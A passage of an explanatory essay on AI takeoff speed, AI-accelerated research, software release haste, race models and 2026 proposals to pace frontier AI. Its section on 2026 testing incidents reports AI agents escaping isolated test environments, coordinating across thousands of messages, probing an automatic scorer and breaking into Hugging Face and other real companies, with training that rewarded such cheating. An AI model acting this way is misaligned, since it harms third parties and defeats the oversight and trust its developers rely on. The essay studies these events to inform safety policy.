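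Christiano answered that when something is obviously valuable, many people try to build it, so somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. He added that new approaches tend to start out worse than old ones, and that investors notice the important ones before they overtake the old ones. He therefore expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it reached its most extreme abilities. He gave about a 30% chance that the world economy would double within one year without first having doubled within four years, and a 10% to 20% chance of anything as abrupt as Yudkowsky imagined.

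Critics replied that Christiano's rule depends on what counts as a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if that includes balloons and airships. The two men may also be right about different measures. In Grace's transatlantic example, aeroplanes improved steadily, but the speed record for the crossing jumped suddenly. AI could likewise get steadily better at research while the damage it can do rises abruptly.

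Christiano never claimed that smooth progress would be safe. In a public lecture in Toronto on 10 November, he said that recursive self-improvement "could cause rapid acceleration" and that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with "material risk" within six to 18 months (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

One of his reasons was a surge of mathematical results from AI in October, which he thought surpassed the previous decade's advances and called an "extremely alarming warning shot". He asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, as he partly acknowledged, because AI research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power. A computer can often check a proof in minutes, while a new training method may need weeks of experiments. But companies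 have far more money at stake in automating AI research than in automating mathematics.

### Starting early to go slowly later

Some people conclude that the safest course is to begin soon and go slowly at the end. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that many at the company preferred "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case, though its two authors do not fully accept it. ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can.) It relies on two claims besides the dangers of a fast takeoff:

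- Takeoff will probably be slower if it starts soon, because there are fewer leading laboratories to coordinate and fewer spare chips for a sudden expansion.
- A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments tend to act only once a problem is visible.

The value of starting early depends on how much time it gains later for the time given up now. One reader of the essay guessed that giving up six months now would gain about three months later. At that rate, starting early is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. Another reader guessed that, for safety research, a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much as a month today, which would make starting early well worthwhile.

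The software loop strengthens the claim about chips. Davidson pointed out that the chips used to train the first AI able to replace human researchers could also run a huge number of copies of it. The more chips exist then, the more AI researchers can start work at once. But a company that hurries to build this AI usually buys chips as fast as it can, which undoes part of the benefit of getting there early. Another reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, hurrying could bring a fast takeoff sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. I find this the hardest objection to answer, since developers have much more control over when they start than over what happens next.

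### Losing control without a jump

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even without a takeoff. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to serve people's interests. As AI takes over more of this work, those reasons weaken. The effects can reinforce each other. A company that needs fewer workers, for example, may use its growing wealth to lobby for laws that favour it over them.

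This can happen without any AI system seeking power or any single step looking alarming. If people's influence over institutions fell by 5% a year, about a fifth would be left after thirty years, although no year would be much worse than the one before. A rule triggered by jumps in capability would miss the whole process.

Gradual change gives people time to object, and they would still have votes, property and courts. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition pushes each company and country to keep replacing people even if most would prefer to stop, and that formal rights protect people less once a government no longer depends on its citizens. Oil-rich states that need little tax revenue are a partial precedent, although some, such as Norway, remain thoroughly democratic. The argument shows that slow progress isn't enough for safety, but faster progress could still be worse because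 laws and institutions would have even less time to adapt.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, also treats control and speed as separate issues. It defends the longstanding practice of using AI to improve AI, but opposes letting AI direct the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. This distinction is useful but may be hard to maintain. If AI produces results faster than people can understand them, human approval could become a formality without anyone deciding to give up control.

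### Is the loop running?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't show whether the work Claude leads is the most important or the easiest.

Anthropic's risk report in August concluded that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, too close to 2 for the difference to mean much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for acceleration.

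METR's larger investigation, which estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, is the best outside evidence so far. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

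The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raises that to 1.9 times. AI would then account for a little under 40% of current progress.

Employees using the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI sped up just under half of the work that much and didn't speed up the rest, research as a whole would go only about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures are compatible, but there is good reason to doubt the larger one. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

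The estimate of 1.9 is also uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The drop may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, by treating Claude Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

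Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which confidently ruled out only training compute as a cause, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

Even a real doubling of the pace of research would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because AI might double the pace once and then hold it there, as a better laboratory instrument would. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue across a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration within a year and couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months, but neither finding shows that the speed-up already sustains itself.

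Data from other companies give a less dramatic picture. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks give tasks 33 and 41 times as long. His estimates rely on the companies' own data and include his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks at OpenAI. They are good evidence that AI agents can't yet do research unsupervised, but an agent that often fails can still speed up research if people can easily discard its failures. OpenAI's later figures also show agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubling between March and October, which doesn't fit Naam's September reading of the company's figures as flat.

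Forecasts have nevertheless moved towards faster progress. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the automation of AI research. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. After METR's report, Shlegeris estimated a chance of about one in three that companies build superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

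Outsiders could settle more of this if companies published more figures about their research. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. In a reply to METR that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much. He defends the redactions by saying the details could help rivals go faster too. That is a fair reason to withhold methods, but a few yearly totals would reveal much less and would show whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last.

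## Haste in building and releasing software

People who say that AI is moving too fast sometimes mean that developers are in a hurry. How fast developers work is different from how fast capability grows. One team can rush out a restaurant-booking app in a weekend, while another spends ten years on a missile-defence system. Haste matters for safety when a team skips or shortens checks that it would have made with more time. If haste makes software less safe, a fast field could do harm because its developers hurry, whatever they are building.

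Frequent releases are not necessarily hasty. A company that releases a new version every six weeks may test each change for longer than one that releases once a year and adds unfinished features just before the deadline.

### One browser at two speeds

Mozilla's change to the release schedule of its Firefox browser was close to an experiment, because the product and most of the staff stayed the same. Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version about once a year. It then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, compared Firefox 3.6 and 4, from the slower period, with Firefox 5 to 9, using bug reports and the automatic reports that Firefox sends when it crashes. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the release schedule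 had no effect.

| Measure | Yearly releases | Six-week releases | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | Similar | Similar | 0.3 |
| Crashes per day | Similar | Similar | 0.73 |
| Running time before a crash | Longer | Shorter | Below 0.001 |
| Share of bugs fixed during testing | Higher | Lower | 0.003 |
| Median time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days | Below 0.001 |
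| Time until half of crash reports came from the new version | 9 weeks (Firefox 4) | 4 weeks (Firefox 7) | Not given |

Users did not report more bugs or crashes per day, but crashes came sooner after they opened the browser. Khomh and colleagues could not tell whether weaker testing or just one or two unusually severe bugs caused this. The high *p*-values don't prove that the two groups were equally reliable, since a study of one browser over two years could easily miss a moderate difference.

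The apparent speedup in repairs may be partly due to how the study measured it. The study measured repair time only for bugs that developers fixed, and they fixed a smaller share under the new schedule. If they fixed the easy bugs and left the hard ones, the median repair time would fall even if no bug was fixed faster. The newest versions had also been out for less time when the study was done, so their slow repairs were less likely to be counted. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013) notes conflicting findings in earlier research on whether rapid releases speed up repairs.

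A repair also doesn't help users until it reaches them. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) found that the Firefox project gave priority to problems developers had solved in the current cycle when it used rapid releases, and to the backlog when it used its older releases. The paper concluded that rapid releases may not be a "silver bullet" for getting repairs to users quickly.

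The shorter cycle brought in bug reports faster than the staff could handle them. Versions on the new schedule received an average of 10.7 reports during testing, compared with 2.6 before. The medians were nearly the same (1.8 and 1.6), so a few versions must have received most of the extra reports. Khomh and colleagues suspect that the increase in reports is why developers fixed a smaller share of the bugs.

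Mozilla could release a version every six weeks and still test each one for longer than that, because it tested several at once. Each version went in turn to three groups of early users, of roughly 100,000, one million and ten million people, before it reached everyone else. It normally spent six weeks with each group, so even a feature that arrived at the last moment for the first group got 12 weeks of testing. A developer who missed a release had to wait only six weeks for the next one instead of a year, and so had less reason to push in a feature that wasn't ready.

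### Faster delivery with AI

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who develop software about how quickly their teams release it and how often releases go wrong. It measures throughput by how often and how quickly changes reach users, and how soon a team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that teams make only because something has broken.

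In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who worked on the research in 2013, recalls that reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent releases. In 2024, however, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput but still reported higher instability.

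Failures can increase quickly when a team releases more often and a larger share of its releases fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team makes 100 releases a year and ten of them fail. If AI lets it make 130 releases but 12% of those fail, it will have almost 16 failures. DORA found no evidence that AI adoption made instability any less harmful to products or to the people working on them. It was testing some people's argument that the instability doesn't matter because a faster team also repairs its mistakes faster.

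Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability "kind of comes second". That explanation is plausible, but DORA's survey, which it describes as "a snapshot, not a video", cannot confirm it. AI tools may cause unstable releases, teams with unstable releases may turn to AI for help, or demanding managers may cause both AI use and unstable releases. DORA compares people with similar traits and working conditions, which helps, but it can't adjust for pressures it didn't measure.

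The answers are also self-reported, and DORA cites an experiment by METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, yet the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Comparing the two years is risky too, because DORA designed a new measure of AI adoption for 2025 that combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. People who have had good results with AI will probably trust it more, so this measure should make AI look better than it is, which makes the higher instability harder to dismiss.

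These results are from mid-2025, when 61% of respondents said they never used AI as an agent working largely without supervision. The results may not apply well to teams whose agents now write most of the code.

### When small changes are safer

Suppose a team has 100 changes to make, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If it releases them all at once, the release has a 63% chance of containing at least one serious fault. If it releases them one at a time, each release has only a 1% chance, but the expected number of serious faults across all 100 is still one.

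Smaller releases make it easier for a team to recover from a failure. If a release with one change fails, the team knows what to undo. If a release with 100 changes fails, finding the faulty one can take seven rounds of testing, even if each round rules out half of the remaining changes. Withdrawing the whole release would also remove the 99 changes that work. A team can also try a small change on 1% of users first, so that most people never encounter a fault that shows up within a day.

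Small, frequent releases help only if faults appear quickly and people can reverse them. A team can withdraw a broken menu but not a million leaked medical records. The benefit also disappears if frequent deadlines lead the team to check each change less carefully. If the chance of a fault per change rises from 1% to 2%, the same number of changes will produce about twice as many faults, however small the releases are.

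### Racing against other teams

Competition might lead a team to drop its checks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose two crashes within five months killed 346 people. According to the article, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. More time would not necessarily have made Boeing more candid, because it would still have had a rival.

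*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure as a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

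A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Take three teams with *μ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, two things happen:

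- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, so the gain is about 0.0067 × *s*.
- It was already going to win a third of the time, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. The loss is about 0.0033.

The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.5. At that level no team can do better by changing its safety alone, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. In general, the teams choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams give the last two rows here:

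| Version of the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Three teams, *μ* = 1.5, *e* = 1, no knowledge of capability | 50% |
| Six teams | 75% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% |
| Range of capability doubled to 3 | 0% |
| Each team knows its own capability | 62.5% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 63% |

A wider range of capability among the teams makes the race safer because cutting precautions is then less likely to change who wins. Knowledge of capability makes the race more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up, but it will take large risks if the two are close.

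Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. One is that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although in practice some precautions save time, as when a test catches a bug before other code depends on it. Another is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A third is that a team with maximum enmity considers a disaster no worse than losing, which is hard to believe if the disaster would kill everyone involved. Teams that feared disaster more than defeat would take fewer risks.

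In the model, the risk is the same whether the teams are one year from their goal or thirty, because only who gets there first matters. A slow field with bitter rivals could therefore be more dangerous than a fast field with one developer. A short doubling time is not evidence of a race, though a race may well produce one.

Gan models the speed of this kind of contest, using the AI Futures Project's scenario with its 75% risk at full speed. In the model, three competing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, whereas a common rule in their joint interest would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between these two cases, or 69% if the risk at full speed is only 25%. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed the scenario assumes,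 so the calculation can't show that real companies are racing that hard.

The two models seem to conflict on openness. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately publishes everything it learns about improving capability. The difference is that Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that know how strong their rivals are, while Gan's companies also get their rivals' methods, so none can pull ahead.

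### The testing incidents of 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on haste in AI development comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when AI agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

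According to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to take place in fictional environments.

Whether haste caused these incidents depends on whether they would still have happened if the companies had taken more time to prepare before testing the same models. The causes the companies give suggest different answers.

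Anthropic's models breached three companies during cyber tests after a "configuration error", as Anthropic called it, gave them access to the open internet (bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). This looks like a typical result of haste, since checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes minutes, but extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check. The company had months in which to look, as OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents from April to July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next.

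OpenAI's isolation failed for a different reason. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested the environment, but that the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws. Longer testing might have found some of these flaws, but no amount could guarantee finding them all. METR adds that the agents communicated through a shared internal service not explicitly designed to keep users apart. A careful design review could have caught that weakness without discovering any new software flaw.

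Many of the agents also had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Someone could have identified them from past results in an afternoon. But removing them all would have made the test less useful, because a stronger model may be able to solve some of them. OpenAI's remedy is to train models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken. That takes longer than removing tasks, and postponing the test until the training was done might have prevented the attack.

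OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during one training run, and that the training had rewarded them. Slower training with the same rewards would have reinforced the same behavior. Spending a few weeks reviewing the run before testing the model might have revealed the problem, though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it did its later review. This account comes from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the training.

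OpenAI had not applied all of its usual safeguards to the tests. In a later experiment, the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure around it. But using every safeguard would partly defeat the purpose of a test meant to measure what a model can do without them. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would not have had this drawback, and OpenAI says its existing monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Connecting that system would probably have caused only a short delay.

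The clearest sign of haste is how soon OpenAI resumed the tests after an earlier failure. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and shut it down. OpenAI rebuilt it within days and restarted the tests, but the people in charge of the response did not know how significant the May observations were. If they had waited until they understood why the service had failed, they might well have connected the failure to those observations.

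After six weeks, the warning had still not reached the right people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company has since set clearer rules about who must act on a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

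Neither company lists competition or a shortage of time among the causes. This is only weak evidence that they were not in a hurry, because a company has good reasons to describe a technical fault in detail and say little about pressure from its managers. METR's investigators spent just six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations that trace such behaviour to its root causes, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

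OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. If a developer keeps training while it investigates an incident, it can have a much stronger model by the end of the investigation than the one that caused the incident.

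## Rules that slow or stop development because it is fast

OpenAI's pause was a response to an incident, and it would have made just as much sense if the company's models had been improving slowly. A rule that slows or stops development because it is fast needs a further argument that speed is either evidence of danger or a cause of it. Halting any field whose progress passes a stated rate treats speed as evidence, while keeping developers from getting ahead of safety work treats it as a cause. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a dangerous capability needs neither claim, since fast progress only makes the rule take effect sooner. Most of the 2026 proposals are worded in terms of speed, but several of them measure something else.

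### Speed triggers

A speed trigger is a rule that imposes duties or halts development when progress passes a stated rate. Three leading AI companies have one in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. All three triggers concern AI that speeds up AI research.

| Framework | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year | A published case that the risk is low, with no automatic halt |
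| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, 2025) | Progress substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Tighter security and a safety case before wide use |

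If AI made research three times as fast, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold but OpenAI would not have reached this OpenAI threshold, although OpenAI's framework also has a separate test for AI that outperforms human researchers. The result also depends on the baseline. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as the company's earlier models did. If those earlier models were already improving 10% faster than the 2018–2024 average, the speed-up over that average is 2.1, and Anthropic has crossed its threshold of 2. METR's range of estimates extends well to either side of 2, so its measurement can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

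Tom Davidson proposes a more detailed trigger in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He would treat any AI that triples a company's pace of software progress, compared with 2020–23, as very dangerous. Software progress here means all improvement that doesn't come from more computing power. For example, if the computing power needed to train a given model used to halve every year, at the tripled pace it would halve every four months and fall to an eighth within a year.

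Davidson wants companies to pause before that point. A company would pause if it made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI was plausibly the reason. The long window prevents a few lucky months from triggering a pause. If AI was very likely the reason, one year's worth of progress in six months would be enough.

The company could carry on only with strong protections, including security that can keep out a foreign government's spies, monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and an outside body that must approve the most important decisions. Davidson also suggests a speed limit. The company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its existing procedures and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would let a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor overtake it.

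Most of his reasons treat speed as a cause of risk. Fast progress makes testing and trust between rivals harder, and it would give whistleblowers less time to speak up. He also treats speed as evidence, since he thinks a tripled pace would probably require AI that can do more than 75% of research tasks. That is much more plausible than the general claim that fast fields are dangerous, because the speed would result directly from the capability he is worried about.

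The trigger's main weakness is delay. Suppose progress jumps overnight to a new pace and stays there. The table gives the time before each version of Davidson's rule would take effect, and how much progress the company would have made by then, measured in months at the old pace.

| New pace | Delay, 18-month window | Progress by then | Delay, 6-month window | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
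| 2 times the old | 18 months | 36 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 27 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 2 months | 20 months | 3 weeks | 7 months |

Even in the fastest case, the longer window allows more than a year and a half's worth of progress at the old pace before anyone has to stop. Davidson anticipates this and adds a second warning sign, a test of whether AI can do a set of research tasks on its own. He gives the example of a company arguing that a model that can't do five tasks out of ten won't speed up research much. His safeguard against the most dangerous kind of acceleration is therefore triggered by what AI can do rather than by how fast it is improving.

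### Pacing

After an open letter of July 2026 called *Pacing the Frontier*, "pacing" became the usual word for slowing AI without stopping it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Another commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit. The top speed in Eth's comparison is about 150 times the starting speed, so two people who support pacing could still disagree about whether to let AI progress double in speed or accelerate much more.

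In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he thought slowing down made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thinks that spending another year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

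Amodei's argument therefore treats speed as a cause of risk, and it depends on how productive safety research is, which determined whether a slower path was safer in Gan's calculations. Amodei doesn't estimate that productivity, but his claim that current models are far better research subjects than older ones gives a reason to want the time now rather than earlier.

The September plan had three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, then the democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and finally they would negotiate with authoritarian governments. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the second step would need an exemption from American antitrust law, and Amodei compared a global speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles.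 A speed limit would be harder to enforce than the first SALT agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, because each side could count launchers by satellite but could not observe how fast a company's algorithms are improving that way.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the speed limit would be a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Safety work would have a narrow exemption, and a government agency could extend the period.

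This design is clever because it limits speed without anyone having to measure it. An inspector needs to know only when training finished and what the company has used the model for since. The design would also prevent a runaway loop in which efficiency doubles faster and faster. If only models at least 60 days old may do research, progress in any 60-day period is limited by what AI could do when the period began.

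The waiting period does much less against a more moderate acceleration. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds it to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. The total delay is therefore about twice the wait, however many AI models the company trains on the way. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the year or two he hoped for. The exact numbers depend on a speculative takeoff model, but the reason behind them seems sound as long as each AI model is only slightly better than the last. If one were a very large advance, going without it for 60 days would slow research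 more.

### The pauses so far

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for its own frontier models. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News, smaller research projects have continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the lost time.

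Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day that training starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But the same critic found the delay listed as a risk to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its stock market listing. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real, even if outsiders can't verify its exact length.

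OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, the company also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a burst of security work. These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive, but weak evidence about longer pauses, because a rival can't catch up much in six weeks.

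### Limits on capability

OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as people become more confident in safety methods and as human abilities grow. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

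The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, in material it hasn't seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a newer model began producing the mathematical results that alarmed Christiano. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68.

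He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's Greg Brockman says this practice may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

Pachocki concedes four difficulties with the measure. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including the written reasoning that has greatly increased what models can do. Finally, no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the remaining error if the lowest possible score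 is 0.60, but only about an eighth if it is 0.30.

The third difficulty looks the most serious for a safety rule. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart. METR's time horizon grew 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. A perplexity limit would have missed almost all of this progress. It might also push developers towards improvements that it can't detect.

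Outside reactions were mixed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doubted that scores from different laboratories can be compared, and that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. OpenAI measured the published scores on its own internal code, so rivals can't run the same test. One METR employee, speaking for himself, still thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing development than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

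Amodei's fifth principle, which he calls pacing, resembles OpenAI's plan more than its name suggests. UA.News describes two versions. The law could cap the computing power companies devote to making AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second, with an agency setting the thresholds. That version doesn't measure the speed of progress, so a company could advance as fast as it liked, provided its safeguards advanced too.

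The AI Futures Project's safety-case regime, which Gan used for calibration, would limit danger itself. But danger is harder to estimate than speed or capability.

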